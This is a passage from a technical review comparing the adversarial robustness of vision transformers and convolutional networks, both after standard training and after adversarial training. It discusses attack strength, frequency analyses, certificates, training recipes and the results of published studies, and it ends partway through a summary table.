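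Benz and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label to search for the smallest successful change. It needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. The white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.468 and 0.371, so the Boundary attack greatly overestimated the smallest change for both models. The overestimate was larger for the ViT, which exaggerated the ViT's advantage.

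Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tried a wider range of attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly. They used radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 for PGD and AutoAttack. They say in their abstract that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but their $\ell_\infty$ results are mixed. ViT-S/16 was the most robust to PGD, while the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16 and T2T-ViT-14.

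Some of these attacks were weak. PGD took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, just enough to reach the edge of the allowed region from the original image. Square ran for 300 iterations, versus 5,000 queries in AutoAttack. One attack, which changes a small number of pixels, fooled every model on every image, so Aldahdooh and colleagues ranked the models by how visibly it had damaged the images rather than by robust accuracy.

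### A comparison of equal-sized models

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such studies compared unequal models. A typical study tested ViT-B (about 86 million parameters) against ResNet-50 (about 25 million). The models also differed in training data, number of epochs (passes through the data) and data augmentation.

They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million parameters and a training recipe that needs no data beyond ImageNet. Both models trained for 100 epochs and reached almost the same clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on the ImageNet validation set, with these results in per cent:

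| Model | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 17.8 | 0.0 |

The larger radius, 4/255, is about 0.0157, nearly 16 times the smaller radius of 0.001. The smaller radius is only about a quarter of a colour level, so if the original image has whole-number colour values, saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value back to its original and removes the attack.

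An advantage at such a radius means that the nearest adversarial example is slightly further away on average. Suppose that for some image it lies at 0.0008 for the CNN and at 0.0012 for the ViT. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ can then fool the CNN but not the ViT, so the ViT scores better on this image. But an attacker allowed 4/255 can make a change 13 times as large as the one needed to fool the ViT and 20 times as large as the one needed to fool the CNN, so the difference has no practical value. Tiny radii are still useful for studying how undefended models differ, because these models all score zero at standard radii.

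Even the remaining 4.3 points may not come from the architecture. Bai and colleagues matched the models' size, data, epochs and clean accuracy, but DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and three strong kinds of data augmentation, while ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent without such augmentation. The models also have different activation functions, which mattered when Bai and colleagues trained both adversarially.

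Differences in training can change the result by more than 4.3 points. Shao and colleagues measured 43.1% for a published DeiT-S under the same attack at the same radius, roughly twice the 22.1% that Bai and colleagues found. The published model had learned partly from a CNN "teacher" (distillation), and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher. The two studies used different numbers of test images, but sampling error is far too small to explain the 21-point gap.

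Shao and colleagues defend their choice of models by arguing that a single training recipe could favour one architecture, so each should have the training that suits it best. This is reasonable for someone choosing between finished models, but the comparison can't show that self-attention is what makes one of them more robust.

### High and low frequencies

The most common explanation for the ViTs' small advantage is that CNNs rely more on high frequencies than ViTs do, and that standard attacks mostly change those frequencies. When an image is written as a sum of wave patterns, high frequencies carry edges and fine texture, while low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness.

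To test this, Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations and then removed part of their frequency range. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ViT-B/16 had 33.4% accuracy when only the high frequencies of the perturbation remained, and ResNet50-32x4d had 3.3%. When only the low frequencies remained, ViT-B/16 had 55.8% and ResNet50-32x4d had 59.0%. Adding a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy but reduced its accuracy on the high-frequency perturbations to 7.3%, which fits the explanation.

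However, the low-frequency filter keeps only 2% of the frequency components (32 × 32 of 224 × 224), while the high-frequency filter keeps 73% (192 × 192). Both filters also act after the attack has finished, so the experiment measures which part of a PGD perturbation did the damage. An attack designed for low frequencies might do much more damage.

When Benz and colleagues filtered the images themselves, removing high frequencies hurt the CNNs more and removing low frequencies hurt the ViTs most, which again fits the explanation. Aldahdooh and colleagues reported a result that conflicts with it. Perturbations computed on a ResNet were concentrated at low frequencies, while those computed on ViTs spread over the whole range. This is weaker evidence than accuracy over a whole test set because it comes from heat maps of example images.

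Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked the frequencies directly. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Writing $M$ for the magnitudes, $\phi$ for the phases and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the transform that turns waves back into pixels, their attacked image is

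$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{ M \delta_{\text{mag}}\, e^{j(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})} \big\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}},$$

with the colour values then clipped to the valid range. They optimised one of the three perturbations at a time, trading the model's loss against the $\ell_2$ distance from the original image.

The pixel attack worked best on two ResNets, and the phase attack worked best on two ViTs and a Swin transformer. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most images, the transformers matched or outperformed the ResNets under the pixel attack but did worse under the magnitude and phase attacks. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its CNN teacher.

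This reversal also depends on the size of the change, which Kim and colleagues measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Above 45 to 50 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.4 to 0.8 colour levels, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks.

The result also suggests that the pixel attack did not find the best perturbations. A pixel attack can change every colour value freely, so it could in principle produce any image that the phase attack produces, with the same PSNR. A perfect pixel attack would therefore be at least as strong as the phase attack. The actual pixel attack was weaker on the ViTs, so some of their apparent robustness to pixel changes came from the optimiser's failure to find stronger perturbations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the search is harder on ViTs because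 their features respond less linearly as the image moves in a straight line through pixel space. They stopped each search after five steps without improvement, and a longer search might have closed the gap.

Their other tests support the idea that the two architectures use different information. They combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another and had the models classify the result. ViT-B chose the class of the image that supplied the phases 33.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. An attack can exploit whichever information a model relies on, so a ViT's reliance on low frequencies protects it mainly from attacks that favour high frequencies.

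### Shift invariance

A CNN recognises a feature wherever it appears in the image, and Benz and colleagues suggest that this makes CNNs easier to attack. They trained three networks, each with between 4.5 and 5 million parameters, on two grey images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and the other with a horizontal one. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an $\ell_2$ change of 12.55 to fool the CNN, 25.06 for the fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT.

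The CNN's perturbation had stripes all over the image, while the fully connected network's had a single stripe in the centre. Since a stripe counts as evidence for the CNN wherever it appears, an attacker can add faint stripes in many places. The fully connected network came close to the ViT without attention, so the difference in this example seems to come from the convolutions.

The toy example uses only two training images, so it can't establish much about photographs, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague. On real images, the same attack needed only 26% more change for the pretrained ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50, whereas the toy example suggests it would need more than twice as much.

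The MLP-Mixer results are a better test of whether attention is responsible. The Mixer uses the same 16 × 16 patches as ViT-B/16 but no attention, and at 0.3 levels PGD attacks succeeded almost equally often against the two models (63.4% and 63.6%). The Mixer also came within about five points of the pretrained ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack in Shao and colleagues' study. Swin-S and T2T-ViT-14 use attention but process local detail more finely, and they did far worse. This suggests that coarse patches contribute more to the small-radius advantage than attention does, although these models also differ in training.

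### Whether attention limits changes in the output

Another possible reason for robustness would be that attention is smooth, so that a small change to the image could only cause a small change in the output. The standard way to make this precise is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For a plain CNN with common activation functions, multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper bound on $K$. The bound is usually loose, but it is always finite.

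Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the usual dot-product attention has no such bound over all possible inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number. Token $i$ then receives the average $f_i = \sum_j P_{ij} x_j$, where the weights $P_{ij}$ are the softmax of $a x_i x_j$ over all $j$, and $a$ is a learned number. If $x_i = 0$, all $N$ weights equal $1/N$, and the derivative is

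$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

With $a = 1$ and the tokens 0, 1 and −1, the variance is 2/3, so the derivative is 1. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is about 6,667, and a slight change to the token at zero shifts nearly all of its attention to one of the distant tokens. There is no limit on how far apart the tokens can be, so no single $K$ works for all inputs.

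Colour values have a limited range, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, so the proof doesn't show that ViTs are fragile on photographs. For this reason, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) doesn't consider the missing global bound a significant limitation in practice. But a finite constant can still be far too large to rule out an attack. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) note that the known bounds grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs.

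So the mathematics gives no reason to expect attention to be smoother than convolution. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also designed a version of attention that has a global bound. It compares queries and keys by distance instead of dot product and uses the same matrix to compute both. They tested it on predicting text, not on attacks against images.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the model's prediction. Since it doesn't depend on any particular attack, it avoids the problem of weak attacks. Shao and colleagues compared ViTs and CNNs using randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe within an $\ell_2$ radius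 of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the value they used, and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. In practice one estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on images with this much noise, so Shao and colleagues trained a denoiser to go in front of each one. At a radius of 0.5, they certified correct predictions for 44.8% of images with DeiT-S, 39.7% with ViT-S/16, 34.8% with ConvNeXt-S, 30.4% with T2T-ViT-14 and 26.8% with ResNet-50.

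These certificates apply to the whole system of noise, denoiser and classifier. On noisy images, the denoiser and ViT-S/16 together classified 64.8% correctly, compared with 47.8% for the ResNet-50 system. This 17-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap between their certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5. Shao and colleagues also found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet. Without a denoiser, the ViT classified only 5.0% of noisy images correctly and the ResNet 6.0%. The ViT's advantage may therefore come largely from how well each classifier works with its denoiser.

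The certified radii are small as well. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by $\varepsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about $388\varepsilon$. A certificate with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 therefore covers every $\ell_\infty$ attack up to about 0.0013, close to the smallest radius in the AutoAttack comparisons. Covering 4/255 would take an $\ell_2$ radius of about 6.1, but none of the systems had any certified accuracy at a radius of 0.9.

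### What later work claims

Mondal and Jagtap (2026) review this literature in *In Transformer We Trust?*. They conclude that ViTs are as vulnerable as CNNs to adversarial attacks, with different weaknesses, and no longer claim a general advantage. They repeat Shao and colleagues' 59.8% against 16.7% but wrongly attribute it to adversarial training. The ViT was trained on clean images, and its accuracy fell to 0.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

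The advantage that Mondal and Jagtap still report for ViTs is on images that nobody has attacked. They cite a study by Paul and Chen that used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are unusually hard to classify. A ViT classified 28.1% of them correctly and a comparable CNN 6.5%. Bai and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction between their matched models. DeiT-S did 9.0 points better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and 9.9 points better on ImageNet-C, which contains images with noise, blur and other common damage. After further tests, they attributed this advantage mostly to the transformer architecture itself. Neither collection tests a model against an attacker who searches for the change most harmful to that model. Against such an attacker, at 4/255, the same DeiT-S classified no images correctly.

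## Vision transformers and CNNs after adversarial training

After ordinary training, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both score 0.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so only adversarially trained models can be usefully compared at that radius. The first adversarially trained ViTs did badly or failed to train, largely because researchers used training recipes designed for clean images. With better recipes, ViTs overtook the older CNNs on ImageNet. Adding a few modern components improved CNNs too, and these CNNs score at least as high as ViTs of the same size.

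### Why the first attempts failed

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S at 4/255 against a one-step PGD attack, which takes much less compute than running a many-step attack on every training image. ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S's training collapsed, leaving it with about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD.

Bai and colleagues traced the collapse to data augmentation. The DeiT-S recipe heavily distorts the training images. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. This stops the ViT from overfitting in ordinary training, but adversarial training adds the attack on top of the distortion, which made the images too hard for DeiT-S to learn. When they instead increased the distortion gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44% accuracy under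 the same attack.

Training DeiT-S like a CNN, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and no strong augmentation, also prevented the collapse, but clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the gradual schedule, and accuracy under 100-step PGD was 8.4 points lower. Conversely, ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser normally used for ViTs, and became unstable with strong augmentation. A model's failure under one training recipe is therefore weak evidence about its architecture.

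### The activation function

With each model on a recipe that worked, DeiT-S was well ahead of the standard ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, the one that DeiT-S uses. The gap disappeared, as these accuracies at 4/255 show (in per cent):

| Model | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
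| ResNet-50, GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The two functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. They look similar, but ReLU has a kink at zero. Between inputs of −0.1 and 0.1, its slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU rises smoothly from about 0.42 to 0.58.

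The usual explanation, described in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022), is the hypothesis of Xie and colleagues (2020) that smoother activations make the inner maximisation easier. An attack step follows the slope of the loss at the current image. In a ReLU network, each unit's slope stays constant until its input crosses zero and then jumps, so the gradient contains no information about the coming change. A one-step attack can't correct its direction afterwards, so the network trains on weaker examples than the radius allows.

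The table is consistent with this explanation. Increasing the attack from 5 to 100 steps lowers the ReLU network's accuracy by 6.4 points, but the GELU network's by only 3.7 and DeiT-S's by 3.6, so short attacks are weaker relative to long ones on the ReLU network.

### What the later recipes changed

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied one training choice at a time on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation radius of 8/255 on both.

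Pretraining on clean images mattered most. A ViT-B trained from random weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it was underfitting. Pretraining on ImageNet raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average, and using the much larger ImageNet-21k gave no further benefit.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any weight update whose gradient is too large, was almost as important. ViT-B reached 48.33% on CIFAR-10 with clipping, but without it the gradients exploded at the start of training and the model ended at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. DeiT-S behaved the same way. Clipping improved Swin-B by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and barely changed the results for CNNs.

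Debenedetti and colleagues worked mainly on ImageNet at 4/255 with XCiT-S12. XCiT is a transformer whose attention relates feature channels to one another instead of tokens, and its blocks also contain small convolutions. With the usual ViT recipe, it scored 28.70% under AutoAttack, far behind the GELU ResNet-50. They then made three changes, one after the other:

- Increasing the attack radius gradually over the first ten epochs raised the score to 29.36%.
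- Removing the heavy augmentation, and keeping only simple crops, flips and colour changes, raised it to 38.78%.
- Increasing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, from 0.05 to 0.5 raised it to 41.78%.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 72% throughout. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples already make training so hard that heavy augmentation uses up the model's capacity without improving generalisation.

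The same light recipe raised DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%. With heavy augmentation, the CNN ConvNeXt-T collapsed to 0.08%, much as DeiT-S did for Bai and colleagues, so the collapse is not unique to attention. With the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44%, higher than both transformers of similar size, although Debenedetti and colleagues had tuned the recipe on XCiT.

Findings differ on whether strong data augmentation helps. Mo and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a small XCiT on 100 ImageNet classes with all sixteen combinations of four strong augmentations. Its accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack was 39.22% without any of them, 38.18% with Mixup and CutMix, and 35.38% with all four. Dataset size may explain the difference, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and smaller datasets tend to need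 more augmentation.

Mo and colleagues also preferred SGD to AdamW. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B scored 49.06% with SGD and at most 46.76% with AdamW. Bai and colleagues had found that SGD hurt DeiT-S, but they removed the strong augmentation at the same time and trained without pretrained weights. These results apply to particular combinations of model, data and starting weights, and don't establish a general rule for ViTs.

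### Weaker attacks at the start

Phasing in the augmentation and phasing in the radius both make the first epochs easier. Mo and colleagues did something similar by weakening the attack itself. An attention block adds its output to its input, $z' = A(z) + z$, so the gradient that passes back through it contains the factor

$$u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1,$$

with $u = 1$ in an ordinary attack. In their first method, $u$ is randomly 0 or 1 for each block, so the attack ignores some of the attention. In their second, the attack removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. Both effects fade to nothing over the first 5 to 20 epochs, and training then continues as usual.

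Together, the two methods raised ViT-B from 49.06% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10. ConViT-S, another transformer, had trained poorly without them and gained much more, rising from 30.60% to 48.85%. The methods mainly help when training is unstable. ViT-B's gain of about one point is small enough that tuning the warm-up length may explain part of it.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, give a mathematical account of how the size of the perturbation affects attention. They analyse a very simple ViT with one attention layer and a fixed linear layer. Each input has $M$ patches. One contains a signal vector $\mu$ that depends on the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can move every patch by up to $\tau$ in $\ell_2$ distance. The outcome depends on how $\tau$ compares with the length of the signal:

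- If $\tau$ is below roughly $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, attention learns to favour the signal patch, as it does in clean training.
- If $\tau$ is larger than that but still a modest fraction of $\|\mu\|$, the attention weights stay close to $1/M$. The model then behaves like a linear classifier, needs about $M$ times as many training steps, and requires a stronger signal or more data.
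- If $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|$, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, given enough data, the model can fit its training set almost perfectly and still generalise, which is what "benign overfitting" means. The robust test error is then at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1 - \tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big), \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}},$$

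where $d$ is the length of a patch vector, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $C$ a constant. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the bound on the clean error. Suppose that bound is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. An attacker with $\tau = \|\mu\|/2$ reduces the exponent to a quarter, and the bound rises to $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.

This theory may help explain why gradually increasing the radius works, since attention could learn to find the signal while the perturbations are still small. But Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed radius throughout training, so they don't prove this. Their main synthetic experiments used at most 22 training examples, and nobody can measure $\|\mu\|$ for a photograph. They also didn't train a CNN on the same data, so their results don't show which architecture is more robust.

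### The strength of the training attack

Recipes and architectures can both affect how strong the training attacks are. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this by comparing a $k$-step attack with a 200-step one:

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}},$$

where $L_k$ is the loss after $k$ steps of PGD. A value of −0.1 means that the short attack reaches a loss 10% below that of the long one. Short attacks came closest to the long attack on XCiT-S12 with the light recipe and on ConvNeXt-T. They did worse on the GELU ResNet-50, and they were extremely ineffective on XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation.

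The models on which attacks that need little compute work best are therefore also the most robust at test time, and they include a CNN. The comparison covers too few models to establish that stronger training attacks caused the higher scores. A larger model, XCiT-L12, gives more direct evidence. After training with one-step attacks, it scored 43.78% under AutoAttack, below the 45.24% of the medium-sized XCiT-M12. Training with two-step attacks raised its score to 47.60%.

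Ten-step PGD alone would not have revealed the problem. The one-step XCiT-L12 had slightly higher accuracy than XCiT-M12 under that attack (52.22% versus 51.50%), but lower accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack (46.14% versus 47.58%).

Debenedetti and colleagues also checked for masked gradients. The accuracy of XCiT-S12 fell steadily to about zero as the radius grew to 16/255. Of the images that survived both APGD attacks, FAB fooled the model on only one and the gradient-free Square attack on none. These results agree with Melis and colleagues' findings for XCiT-L12, so a stronger attack would probably lower these transformers' scores only slightly.

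### Which components help

ConvNeXt-T has no attention, so its lead over ResNet-50 must come from something else in its design. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T one step at a time. They trained each version for 16 epochs against one-step attacks at 4/255 and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with the two APGD attacks. The table gives some of their results in per cent. The $\ell_2$ attack had a radius of 2, and none of the models was trained against it.

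| Model | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| with GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| with patchified stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| with patchified stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| with patchified stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |
| the same, with layer scale removed | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |

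A patchified stem is a first layer whose filters don't overlap, so it cuts the image into patches as a ViT does. Depth-wise convolutions filter each feature map separately, which takes fewer parameters, so Croce and Hein widened the network to keep its size about the same. Layer scale multiplies each block's output by learned factors.

GELU alone added 1.5 points under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 9.1 points in the study by Bai and colleagues. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.5-point gain could be due to chance. GELU added 6.0 points when the network also had a patchified stem, although the stem by itself didn't help against this attack. The benefit of a smooth activation therefore depends on the rest of the network and on the training.

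Croce and Hein then trained three of the networks for 100 epochs. The GELU ResNet-50 scored 36.7%, the ResNet with all three changes 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T 46.2%. Most of ConvNeXt's advantage over ResNet-50 thus comes from a few changes that don't involve attention. On the same images, DeiT-S scored 35.6% and XCiT-S12 41.7%.

These longer runs didn't all use the same number of attack steps. The modified ResNet and ConvNeXt-T had suffered from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the one-step training attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. Croce and Hein therefore used up to three steps for the modified ResNet and up to two for ConvNeXt-T. They also trained the ordinary GELU ResNet-50 with two steps, and it did no better than Bai and colleagues' one-step version, so the extra steps alone don't explain the gap.

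### Attacks that training did not cover

Transformers look better relative to CNNs when the attack isn't limited by the norm used in training. Croce and Hein tested seven models trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 against other kinds of attack. The $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of all changes to 75, the $\ell_0$ attack changes at most 100 pixels by any amount, and the frame attack changes a border two pixels wide. The table gives accuracies in per cent for five of the seven models.

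| Model | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 2 | $\ell_1$, 75 | $\ell_0$, 100 pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GELU | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

An attacker who spreads an $\ell_2$ change of 2 evenly over the image moves each of the 150,528 colour values by only 1.3 levels. Concentrating the change on 5,000 values moves each of those by about 7 levels, well beyond the 4 levels used in training. DeiT-S withstands such changes much better than ConvNeXt-T, although it is about ten points worse under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

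The patchified stem accounts for much of this. In the 16-epoch runs, it raised the ResNet's $\ell_2$ accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%. Croce and Hein conjecture that the stem reduces the number of dimensions, which brings the norms closer together, since $\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$ for an input with $d$ dimensions. The stem isn't sufficient, though, since ConvNeXt-T also has one and layer scale alone lowered its $\ell_2$ accuracy by about 7 points.

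Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 architectures with the same recipe at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and also attacked them at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 40. In their worst-case score, an image counts as correct only if every attack fails. The table shows nine of these models.

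| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer | 12.4 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | hybrid | 17.0 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| ViT | transformer | 9.8 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| MLP-Mixer | neither | 0.7 | 31.81 | 29.27 | 36.50 | 27.42 |
| VGG | CNN | 14.7 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
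| Swin | transformer | 27.4 | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| WideResNet | CNN | 55.9 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| ResNet | CNN | 23.5 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| CvT | hybrid | 19.5 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

The ResNets perform best under the attack used in training, but several transformers do best in the worst case. Attention doesn't distinguish the more robust models from the less robust ones. MLP-Mixer has no attention and far fewer parameters than ViT but comes close to it, VGG is level with Swin, and CvT, which uses attention, ranks last of the 20 models. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ scores come from PGD alone, so they may be too high for some models.

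Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that most weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A high value means a greater risk of overfitting. For linear classifiers whose weights have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\Theta$, adversarial training with $n$ examples of dimension $d$ raises the upper bound on this complexity by

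$$\frac{\epsilon\,\Theta\, d^{\,1 - 1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is $\sqrt{d}$ for $p = 2$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, and 1 for $p = 1$. The $p = 1$ limit favours sparse weights, and PVTv2 and CoAtNet did have the sparsest weights.

However, the formula doesn't explain the results well. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can move a linear score by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, and the formula's numerator is the largest value of this quantity that the limit on the weights allows. The formula therefore concerns the $\ell_\infty$ attack, where the ResNets did better than the sparse transformers. It is also a result about linear models, and sparsity is only correlated with robustness in the deep networks.

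### CIFAR-10 and generated training images

On small images, CNNs stayed ahead for longer. Mo and colleagues compared models of similar size and found that ResNet-50 beat the smallest Swin by 49.02% to 43.98% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, which has larger images, Swin won by 71.80% to 61.00%. They trained the ViTs with the new recipe and the CNNs with a default one, so architecture may not explain the whole reversal. On the full ImageNet, their Swin-B scored 38.61%, compared with 38.14% for WideResNet-50-2, then the best CNN on RobustBench. RobustBench uses 5,000 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that Swin-B is more robust.

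The amount of training data seems to matter more than image size. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10, it scored 39.49% from scratch, 47.88% with additional synthetic images, and 56.14% after adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. The last figure slightly exceeds the 54.92% of a WideResNet-28-10 pretrained on a reduced-resolution ImageNet.

Wu, Song and colleagues took this much further in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They added 50 million images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set and used ViTs with patches of only 2 × 2 pixels. They trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its attacked version. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

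The paper's headline result is 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for ViT-L/2 (one table gives 74.94%). The previous best WideResNet in the main comparison scored 71.07%, but it trained for 2,000 epochs and ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 scored 72.17%.

The smaller ViT-B/2 allows a closer comparison. After 2,000 epochs with the same 50 million generated images, it scored 71.31% and a standard WideResNet-70-16 scored 70.69%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each score is about 0.45 points. The 71.31% is the best of five test scores that Wu and colleagues report for different values of $\beta$. At the value that works best for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%, a lead of 0.3 points.

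ViT-B/2 has a clearer advantage in efficiency. It matches the WideResNet with 85 million parameters instead of 267 million and a little over half the computation per image. Wu and colleagues trained their ViTs with the Lion optimiser, but this doesn't explain the result, because Lion raised a smaller WideResNet's score by only 0.1 points. With SGD, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, which again contradicts the advice of Mo and colleagues, whose ViTs started from pretrained weights.

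The generated images made a far larger difference than the architecture. In shorter runs of 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 scored 56.85% under 40-step PGD with real images only and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated, a difference of about 17 points. These scores are not comparable with the AutoAttack figures because PGD is a weaker attack.

The next table lists AutoAttack scores from these studies. The models in the ImageNet rows were trained on the standard ImageNet set of about 1.3 million images.

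| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Training data | Radius | AutoAttack (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | CNN | 25 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 26.41 | Bai and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, GELU | CNN | 25 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 35.51 | Bai and colleagues |
| DeiT-S, gradual augmentation | ViT | 22 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 35.50 | Bai and colleagues |
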